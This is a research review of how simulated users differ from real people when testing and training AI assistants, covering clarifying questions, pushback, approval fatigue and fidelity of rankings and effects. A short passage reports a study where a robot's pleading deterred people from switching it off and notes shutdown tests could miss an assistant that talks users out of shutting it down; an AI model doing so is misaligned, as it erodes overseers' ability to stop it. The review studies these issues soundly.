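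Users' feelings are also hard to judge from the text. When a language model rated shoppers' satisfaction and frustration, its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports. Human readers did no better. People evidently keep much of their dissatisfaction to themselves, so an assistant that waits for a complaint will miss some of it.

### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

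A simulated user can both volunteer information up front and answer questions fully and willingly. The first leaves the assistant less to ask about, so an experiment understates the value of questions. The second makes the experiment overstate that value, as in the yoga example.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people ask an assistant to free some disk space, and 100 of them want to keep their photos. The assistant deletes the photos unless the user has told it not to. Of the 100 who want to keep them, 40 say so in the first message. If the assistant asks the other 60 whether to keep their photos, half give a clear answer, so asking saves 30 people's photos. The rest ignore the question or reply "whatever you think", and lose their photos.

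| Users who want to keep their photos | Mention them unasked | Left to ask | Answer clearly | Saved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 60 | half | 30 |
| Simulator that only front-loads | 80 | 20 | half | 10 |
| Simulator that only answers fully | 40 | 60 | all | 60 |
| Simulator that does both | 80 | 20 | all | 20 |

The benefit of asking is proportional to (1 − m) · r, where m is the share of these users who mention the photos unasked and r is the share of the others who answer clearly. The benefit falls when users give more information upfront, because m rises, and grows when they answer more fully, because r rises.

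The simulator that does both understates the benefit of asking here, at 20 collections saved instead of 30. If only a quarter of people answered clearly, asking would save 15 collections with people and still 20 with the simulator, which would then overstate the benefit. The direction of the simulator's bias therefore depends on the share of people who answer clearly, and in this example it reverses at one third.

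The error can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose each question is one-eighth as bad as losing a photo collection. The assistant has to ask everyone who hasn't mentioned photos, including the 100 users who don't care about them. That means 160 questions to people, which together are as bad as losing 20 collections, and 120 to simulated users, which are as bad as losing 15. Measured in collections, the net benefit of asking is 20 − 15 = 5 with the simulator. With people it is 30 − 20 = 10 if half answer clearly, but 15 − 20 = −5 if only a quarter do. In the last case, an experimenter who trusted the simulator would release an assistant whose questions did more harm than good.

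We also can't tell from an inflated success rate whether a simulator overstates or understates the benefit of asking. When half the people answer clearly, the assistant succeeds with 70% of all people if it can't ask and 85% if it can. With the simulator that does both, the figures are 90% and 100%. The simulator overstates both success rates but understates the benefit of asking, at 10 percentage points instead of 15. Zhou and colleagues' finding that assistants succeed more often with simulated users could therefore come with either bias. To find out which, they would have had to run the same tasks with an assistant that wasn't allowed to ask.

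### Which bias an experiment is likely to have

Which biases are possible depends partly on the experiment's design. In τ-bench, the simulator writes its own opening message, so both biases are possible. Other experiments fix the opening by removing a detail from a complete request, as Sehwag and colleagues do, or by starting from a question that is already ambiguous. The simulator then cannot front-load information, so any bias in its behaviour comes mostly from its answers. However, the experimenter decides how much the user leaves out. If real requests are more complete than the edited ones, the experiment will make clarifying questions look more necessary than they usually are.

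Researchers often instruct simulated users to answer fully. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tell their simulated user that it knows what it meant and should answer each clarifying question in one sentence, using the background information. If the background doesn't contain an answer, the simulated user must call the question irrelevant. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of question answering over several turns, the prompt contains one expected question and its scripted answer. The simulator returns that answer if the assistant's question means something similar to the expected one, and otherwise replies "irrelevant".

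A simulated user with perfect answers on file can also understate the value of some questions because, like ClarEval's lookup table, it can reject a useful question that nobody foresaw. Suppose the expected question is which year's tax return the user means, and the assistant instead asks whether the user wants the one they filed last spring. A person would say yes or name the right year. A simulator that treated the two questions as different would answer "irrelevant", and the experiment would record a useful question as wasted.

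Human studies show why guessing r is unsafe. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant with simulated users who could lose patience. Real participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the simulated impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. If so, r falls as the conversation proceeds rather than being a fixed trait of the user, and it may fall faster with an assistant that asks its best questions first.

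*Is That Clear?* (2026) compares people's experience with and without clarifying questions. Participants who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they rated the responses only slightly more useful (5.6, against 5.4 without questions), a difference that could easily be chance. This is the right kind of comparison for measuring the overall benefit of asking. However, ratings don't show whether a response met the user's goal, and participants who feel understood may overlook a response that is wrong.

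Existing comparisons between people and simulators don't give values for m and r. Zhou and colleagues count words and identifiers, but a customer can give an order number, an email address and a postcode without mentioning the one preference that should change what the assistant does. To estimate m and r, someone would have to go through human and simulated conversations for the same tasks and mark whether the user volunteered each detail that affects the right action, gave it when asked, or never gave it. The 495 human conversations on τ-bench would be a good place to start, because the written instructions already list those details.

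## Correction: how simulated and real users react when the assistant is wrong or disagrees

An assistant that waits for approval, or that acts and invites objections, relies on the user to object when something is wrong. Experiments with simulated users can test this kind of deference only if the simulated users object when real users would.

Real users object often, at least in programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding assistants. Anthropic's Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Developers interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, and in another 46% they corrected the result, rejected it or reported a failure. The developers chose to publish their sessions, and a language model classified their messages, so these rates may not be typical. Still, they suggest that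 people steer coding assistants much more by correcting them than by answering their questions.

Simulated users can't always correct an assistant in the ways real users can. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from these sessions, has a simulated user whose conversations annotators could not reliably tell from real ones. But the simulated user can't interrupt the assistant mid-turn, so researchers can't use it to test whether an assistant would stop if interrupted halfway through deleting a folder.

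### The stance gap

Huang tested whether simulated users react to disagreement as people do. The study uses WildChat conversations in which the user stated a position and the assistant either challenged or explicitly endorsed it. A simulator received the same conversation up to that point and could either write the user's next message or not reply. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages without being told which were which. A message counted as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

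For either kind of user, the effect of the assistant's stance is

Δ = P(pushback | challenge) − P(pushback | endorsement),

and the stance gap is

D = Δ_sim − Δ_real.

D is negative when the simulator's pushback changes less than people's. It measures effect fidelity, not level fidelity.

The main comparison covers 1,777 conversations in which both the real user and the simulator replied. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, a difference of 12.3 percentage points. The main simulator, a GPT model called Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. D, the simulator's difference minus the real users' difference, was therefore −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to −0.08.

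Other models did better on this measure. The Claude figures below come from about 200 conversations and the others from the full set.

| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% | – |
| Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 |
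| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 |

Sonnet and Opus responded to the assistant's stance about as much as people did, but they objected more than twice as often. An experimenter could use them to compare a blunt assistant with an agreeable one, but not to predict how many users would complain about either. Haiku's objection rates were closest to people's, though the sample was too small to show whether the assistant's stance changed Haiku's rate and Luna's by different amounts.

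When challenged, Luna said the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ...") in 21.2% of its replies, compared with 5.7% for real users. Huang did not count these replies as pushback. A language model classified about half of 40 such replies as insisting on the original request and the other half as reinterpreting it, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned. The stance gap, D, shrinks to between −0.08 and −0.05 if 30% to 50% of these replies count as pushback, and disappears if all of them do.

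### Disputing whatever is wrong

Huang also had a language model judge whether the assistant's position was correct. A challenge was correct if the assistant was right to object, and an endorsement was correct if the user's claim was right.

| The assistant | Pushback from people | Pushback from Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
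| Endorses a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The strangest result is in the last row, where Luna disputes the position it is supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, since an outside observer would have to wait forever to see anything cross the edge. The assistant agreed that the observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna objected that the infinite wait was only an artefact of the coordinate system. Luna corrected the user's own claim in ten of 20 such conversations, and no real user did.

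This pattern would predictably distort an experiment on deference. When an assistant goes along with a mistaken user, Luna would object more than half the time, but a person would object only about one time in eight. A developer relying on Luna could conclude that agreeing with users is fairly safe because they will soon notice the mistake. Luna would also hide the extra pushback that disagreement provokes, since it pushes back equally often whether the assistant challenges or endorses, while people push back more than twice as often when challenged.

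The correctness pattern holds under every definition of pushback that Huang tried, but Huang did not plan the analysis in advance. The judge also came from the same model family as Luna, so "incorrect" may partly mean "incorrect according to GPT models". With Claude Opus 5.5 judging 150 of the challenges instead, Luna's pushback still doubled when the assistant was wrong, from 25% to 50%, but real users' pushback also rose, from 14% to 27%. People may therefore be more sensitive to the assistant's mistakes than the table suggests.

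The main result also has limits. The assistant's stance was not randomly assigned, and Huang found the challenges and endorsements by different methods, so the two groups also differ in topic and length. In the largest batch found by a single method, D was −0.08, with an interval that just reached zero. With one alternative judge, D was close to zero on 100 conversations. The challenges were unusually clear, and in a random sample of challenges only 8–10% of real users pushed back. The main figures also leave out users who never replied. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, and when leaving was counted as no pushback in a subset of 300 conversations, D was −0.17.

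### The curse of knowledge

Huang suggests that a "curse of knowledge" makes Luna behave like an expert checking facts. Economists used the phrase in 1989 to describe how well-informed people struggle to ignore what they know when they predict what less-informed people will do. A language model simulating a confused user still contains the information that user is supposed to lack, and this may affect its replies.

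The clearest evidence of such leakage comes from reading tests. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six language models the tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 had taken. They prompted the models with a description of a typical fifth-grade pupil who might not always answer correctly. The real pupils got 69% of the questions right, while the simulated pupils got between 96% and 99%. Within a model family, the more capable model usually matched the children less closely. Random guessing matched the real spread of scores better than any of the models did.

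It is much easier to make a simulator less accurate than to make it fail on the same questions as people. When Balog and Bakken randomly flipped some of the simulator's correct answers until its average score matched the pupils', there was almost no correlation between the questions it got wrong and those the pupils found hard. Limiting what the model could remember worked better. In one version, the model wrote down at most four facts from the text and then answered using only those. With Llama-3.3-70B, this reduced the gap between the simulator's and the pupils' average scores from 28 percentage points to 4. But the correlation between question difficulty for the simulator and for pupils was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. An experimenter who adds random mistakes to a simulated user's approvals can expect the same problem. The simulated user may make mistakes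 as often as real users do, but on different actions.

Simulated users also ask questions that draw on knowledge a real user probably wouldn't have yet. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, gave eight models the background to 100 search tasks, such as worrying about a friend's health after a trip to Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but one model searched for the difference between classic and variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, terms that the person would probably have met only in the results. About 7% of the specific terms in the simulated searches seemed to come from the answers, though human checkers confirmed only about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed. Telling the models to avoid such terms reduced the problem but did not remove it.

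These studies show that simulators use knowledge their characters lack, but they don't show that this explains Luna's pushback. Huang did not measure what Luna or the real users knew. When Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, its pushback against endorsements of incorrect claims fell from 57% to 41%. Its pushback against incorrect challenges barely changed, from 54% to 52%, although the curse of knowledge should affect both kinds of pushback. Even the improvement on endorsements may have come from the instruction to react to agreement. Showing Luna real users' replies to similar challenges and endorsements had no clear effect on the stance gap.

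### Customers who don't walk away

People sometimes object by not answering, or by giving a short excuse and leaving. Simulated users rarely do this, and Zhou and colleagues found that they also use less accusatory language than real customers. In τ-bench, the simulated customer ends the conversation once its goal is met, so it can't lose interest in the goal.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines real decisions with money at stake. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales assistant and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. In 793 of them, the parent paid. Chen cut 374 of the conversations at up to three points each, gave a simulator the conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and compared the simulator's next message with the parent's. A language model rated each message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

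Simulated parents were too keen by an average of 0.09 of a step when the real parent eventually bought, and 0.40 of a step when the real parent didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25% of messages and considered the offer in 22%, while their simulated counterparts resisted in 13.5% and considered it in 40%. In one case, the simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real parent had written "Busy".

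Allowing the simulator to be bored, impatient or silent seemed to solve the problem on average, but it became too reluctant in the buyers' conversations (−0.19) and remained slightly too keen in the non-buyers' (+0.10). The difference between the two groups barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested, but not which users it should portray that way.

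But even a perfect simulator would show a difference of this kind. Suppose that after the same conversation, half of parents say "busy" and never buy, while the other half ask the price and do buy. A simulator that reproduced this split would still ask the price in half of the non-buyers' conversations and say "busy" in half of the buyers'. It would seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers, because the parents' replies reflect intentions that the simulator has no information about. The instructed simulator's errors fit this pattern well.

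Comparisons that don't sort customers by what they did later provide stronger evidence. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers considered the offer, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the two groups responded almost identically. An assistant trained with this simulator would learn that pressure works, and might treat a customer's continued interest as permission to go on. These results come from one service, and a language model assigned the scores, though a model from a different family reproduced the main pattern.

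In a deference experiment, the researcher can give the simulator the information it lacked here by stating in the hidden goal that the user is privately reluctant. The simulator would still have to show that reluctance as people do, with an excuse or silence, so that the assistant has to decide whether "busy" means no.

### People check less after answering questions

Even users who are willing to object may not check what the assistant says, and the assistant's questions can make this more likely. *Is That Clear?* found that participants felt better understood after answering questions, and also tested how carefully they read what came next.

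The researchers randomly assigned 180 people to an assistant that either asked two questions before answering or asked none. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Every decision had three parts, each combining a firm requirement with a preference left to the person. One of the assistant's three responses met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves, follow that choice, and then recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

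| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the user named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last could be due to chance. People who answered questions accepted 60% of responses when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and 43% when it was elsewhere. They named the fault in 23% and 37% of cases, respectively. They also reported less need to double-check the assistant's plans, although their general trust in it was no higher.

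Part of the increase in acceptance is a real benefit of asking. Without questions, the assistant picked the user's preferences at random, so people had more reasons to request changes. Requests about preferences fell from 19% of responses to 11% when the assistant asked first. Better-matched preferences can't easily explain why people named fewer faults in the parts they had been asked about, since the broken requirement was on the screen in both cases. The researchers suggest that people regarded those parts as settled, or were reassured by seeing their own choices in the response, but the study can't separate these explanations.

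Suppose 40 of every 100 responses are faulty when the assistant doesn't ask questions, and asking reduces this to 35. At the acceptance rates in the study, people would accept 15.6 faulty responses without questions (40 × 0.39) and 18.2 with them (35 × 0.52). Asking would have to eliminate a quarter of all faulty responses to keep the number accepted from rising. Users failed to name 62% of the faults without questions and 70% with them, so keeping the number of unnamed faults from rising would require a reduction of about 11%.

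Many simulated users can't show this downside, because they judge the result against the goal and ignore how the assistant arrived at it. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) gives its simulator the correct result in advance and instructs it to keep guiding the assistant until the task is done properly. Such a user accepts no faulty responses, so any question that prevents a fault looks like a gain. A simulator that misses a fixed share of faults can't show the downside either. At a constant acceptance rate of 39%, it would accept 13.7 of the 35 faulty responses in the example, and asking would again appear to help.

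Simulated users aren't always strict. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulated user who wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel was about equally positive whether the assistant delivered image files or only prompts. To reproduce the effect of asking, though, a simulator would have to become more lenient after answering questions, especially about the parts those questions covered. No simulator took part in *Is That Clear?*, so whether any model does this is unknown. Researchers could find out by giving simulated users the same decisions and planted faults.

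### Approval and shutdown

Requests for approval raise a similar problem, because people get used to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the assistant's requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most individual actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a mistake in itself. To find out whether people would stop a harmful one, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

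Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful. If people did approve 86% of bad actions, though, their approval would be a weak safeguard. In the earlier worked example, deferring to people who approved bad actions at that rate and refused no good ones would be worth about −0.22, compared with 0.1 for acting at once.

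A simulated user doesn't get tired of approving things unless the experimenter makes it, and checking takes it no effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. An experiment on approval should therefore include long runs of harmless requests before the harmful one, and record how much work a refusal takes.

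One way to control this is to have a fixed rule make the simulated user's decisions. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), such a rule approves, declines or postpones each request based on factors such as the time of day, the user's persona and previous decisions, and the language model only puts the decision into words. An experimenter could build a measured human pattern, such as the fall from 17% to 5%, into the rule. The simulated user would then be careless at a known rate, but only for the kinds of request already tested on people.

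An assistant can influence a user's decision about whether to shut it down. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot and then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared, and 13 of those people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Some who left it on felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, while others were curious or afraid of doing something wrong. Leaving the robot on did no harm, so people might be more willing to switch it off if it were about to delete their files.

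Many shutdown tests would miss this effect. If a simulated user gives the shutdown command at a fixed point, the experimenter sees only whether the assistant obeys. An assistant that always obeyed would pass, even if it regularly talked people out of giving the command.

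## Do results obtained with simulated users hold for people?

Simulated users can differ from people in noise, style and corrections, and experimenters can still draw the right conclusion from them. Researchers have compared results from simulated users with results from people for success rates, rankings of assistants, the benefits of training and the effects of a change. These comparisons have mostly measured task success or preference rather than deference.

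### Success rates

Seshadri and colleagues compared people with a simulated user on 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o was the assistant in every conversation and also played the simulated user. To cover a range of difficulty, the researchers ran each of the benchmark's shopping tasks five times with the simulated user, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of the chosen tasks.

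GPT-4o completed 45.2% of the tasks with the American participants. The matching figure for the simulated user is 50%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The two averages are close only because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues measure these errors with a calibration formula:

ECE = Σ wᵢ · |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|.

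Here sᵢ is the assistant's success rate at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. The result was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4o never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user and 39.0% of the time with people.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator. An assistant that completes a task 20% of the time has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row, so a few tasks probably landed in the hardest group through bad luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap on the moderate tasks, because GPT-4o averaged 68% across all 115 shop tasks with this simulator, and fresh runs of the moderate group would be more likely to come out above 60% than far below it. The evidence for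 the overestimate is therefore stronger than the evidence for the underestimate, although it comes from only three tasks.

No single simulated score could have matched all the participants, because GPT-4o completed 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

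The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Calibration errors for such small groups also need careful interpretation, because they average absolute gaps, and chance differences always increase that average. A group of 40 people provides about 27 conversations at each level. If the true success rate at a level is 50%, chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 8 points, even with a perfect simulator. The errors of 13 to 19 points for the younger groups are larger than that, but the differences among those groups may be due to chance.

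The choice of simulator also affects the score. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an assistant could mistake this difference for progress. Experimenters cannot correct for the simulator by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap varies between studies. With the most favourable simulators, Zhou and colleagues found an overall gap of about 14 points, compared with about 5 in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

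### Rankings of assistants

A simulator that inflates every assistant's score may still rank them correctly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. The participants either worked through a maths problem with an AI tutor or wrote a document with an AI's help, and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user on the same problems and documents and, in a separate role, rated the assistants.

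For each activity, the researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. They compared how the groups ranked using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Conversation that GPT-4o rated | Correlation with human ratings, maths | Correlation with human ratings, documents |
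|---|---|---|
| The original human conversation | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Simulated user with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Simulated user without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The top row shows how much agreement falls when a person holds the conversation but a model rates it. Replacing the person with a well-prepared simulated user lowers agreement only slightly further in maths tutoring, but by 0.19 in document writing. A maths conversation with a simulated user given a profile cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for one with a person.

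The profiles may make these results look better than an experimenter could achieve with a new assistant, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same human conversation that the simulator then imitated. If a confusing tutor caused a student to ask for more repetition, a profile that recorded this habit would give the simulator a clue about the tutor. An experimenter testing a new assistant has no human conversations with it from which to write profiles.

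A simulator could also reproduce the document ranking reasonably well just by identifying the weakest assistants, because people gave most of the assistants similar ratings and two small Phi-3 models lower ones. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, ten of the assistants scored between 9.02 and 9.10 for how well they worked with the user on a document. No people took part in that comparison, and the earlier correlations don't justify trusting an order based on hundredths of a point.

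When two human participants wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the conversation differed by more than one point in 42% of cases. A simulator can therefore match the average while being wrong about most individuals, as a larger experiment found.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second had extra training on the preferences of many people, the third had also learned from the participant's own past ratings, and the fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant.

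The simulated users put the four assistants in the same order as people did, with the individually trained one first and the prompted one last. But they picked the participant's favourite only 32.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. These simulators could help a developer choose one assistant for everybody, but they would be of little use for identifying which users want an assistant that asks more questions.

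Even the average was reliable only because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the assistants. Simulated users gave first place to the assistant they saw first in 44.9% of trials and to the one they saw last in 7.2%. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. If an experimenter always showed the more cautious assistant first, simulated users would tend to prefer it regardless of its merits.

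In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a simulated twin of each person repeat the tasks. The twins' decisions to buy or not matched those of the people well, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1, but only about 2% of pairs chose the same product. F1 can also be high without much insight into the shopper, because if 82% of people bought something, a twin that always bought would score 0.9.

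### Assistants trained with simulated users

A poor simulator gives developers misleading scores when used for testing, and changes the assistant itself when used for training. Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters in training by training copies of one small assistant, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with different simulated users. Two language models that knew the user's goal scored each conversation, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The starting model, the scoring models and the training method stayed the same, so differences between the trained assistants came from the simulated users.

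One copy of an assistant was trained with a role-playing simulator, and another with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Both simulators were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred.

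| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training an assistant with the role-playing simulator produced no detectable benefit for people, but a developer who tested the assistant only with that simulator would have seen a large benefit. Suh and colleagues show this by testing each assistant with several simulators, including a second fine-tuned one that was not used to train any of the assistants. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

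| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The role-play-trained assistant scored as well as its rival with the simulator used in its training, but fell about 10 points behind with the fine-tuned simulators. People also preferred the rival. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator can therefore reveal that an assistant has adapted too closely to the one it trained with. It can't replace a human study, because the role-play-trained assistant still scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with both fine-tuned simulators, while people saw no improvement. Some of those 12 points may reflect the judges' preferences, since training used the same kind of score as its reward.

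Making the role-playing simulator more realistic improved the trained assistant's results on WildBench. In this benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, the assistant writes the next reply and other language models check it against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the plainest role-playing simulator beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. Starting each training conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time.

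When the researchers built the persona version on a larger, newer model with 32 billion parameters, the win rate was 63.3%, which was not a statistically significant change. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate rose from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more about how people write.

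WildBench somewhat favors the fine-tuned simulators because its conversations come from the same source as their training data, though the researchers kept the two sets separate. The human study doesn't have this problem, but it included only the simplest role-playing simulator, so it doesn't show whether an assistant trained with personas would also have failed to please people.

The type of task also mattered. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points more requirements met, and there was no significant difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that this is because success in maths and coding depends mostly on solving the problem, while success in writing depends on following what the user wants as the conversation develops. If so, a poor simulator would do the most harm in conversations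 where asking the user questions is most useful. But the human study can't show whether either assistant asked at the right moments. Participants chose a reply at every turn, which may count against questions, because a draft is useful immediately and a question helps only later.

### A human model that combined imitation and planning

The training of AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, did carry over to people, though its simulated human was not a language model. The human player can see the plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer the plan from the blocks the player places and breaks. Before training the assistant, the researchers compared eight models of the human player, and the table shows four of them.

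| Model of the human | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking with planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

Each model's prediction error is its cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns lower probabilities to the actions people took. The reward-seeking models worked faster than people and in ways people don't. The imitation model, trained on just 18 sessions with five people, predicted individual actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated until it was building at half the human pace. The combined model starts from the actions that the imitation model rates as likely and looks ahead to favour those that bring the house closer to completion. It predicted single actions slightly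 less accurately than the imitation model, but its behaviour over a whole session was much closer to that of people.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each resulting assistant with the other human models, much as Suh and colleagues did, and the combined models generally produced the best assistants. With the chosen model, AssistanceZero reduced the simulated human's building actions from 245 to 179 and built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced the simulated human's actions only to 241 and built about 3%.

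Real players ranked AssistanceZero above the imitation-trained assistant, matching the result with simulated users. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than on their own, so the direction of the benefit held too.

The human study compared ways of training an assistant, not ways of modelling a human, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the combined human model. An assistant trained with a reward-seeking human model might have done well too. The setting also removes many difficulties of conversation, because the plan stays visible and never changes, and players communicate by placing and breaking blocks. AssistanceZero is good evidence that a simulated human can be useful in training, but much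 weaker evidence about simulated users who have to put their wishes into words.

### Effects of a change

Experimenters often want to know the effect of changing one thing, such as how an assistant asks for approval. For this, simulated users need effect fidelity, meaning that the change affects them as it would affect people. Huang found this in some simulators, even though they pushed back too much. Social science offers much more evidence, but it concerns single answers to survey questions rather than conversations.

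Language models often predict correctly that an effect exists. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 156 published studies with language models. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

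An 81% detection rate means much less alongside an 83% false-positive rate. Suppose a simulator had both rates, and an experimenter used it to test 200 changes, half of which affected people. It would detect 81 of the 100 real effects and report 83 false ones, so a significant result would be about as likely to be false as real. Simulators probably do somewhat better than this, because the two rates are the highest across several models and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.

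Simulated effects also tend to be too large. According to *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues used language models to forecast 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects but systematically overstated them. An experimenter could use such forecasts to choose which changes to test on people, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a change's benefit is worth the interruption it causes.

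A simulator's accuracy in predicting individual answers is weak evidence that it estimates treatment effects accurately. In the climate experiment described earlier, Li and Ji compared three language models with two ordinary regression models. Both kinds predicted individual answers about equally well, with average errors on a 100-point scale of 24 to 26 points for the language models and 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the language models' estimates of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting individual answers and errors in estimating treatment effects was only 0.10.

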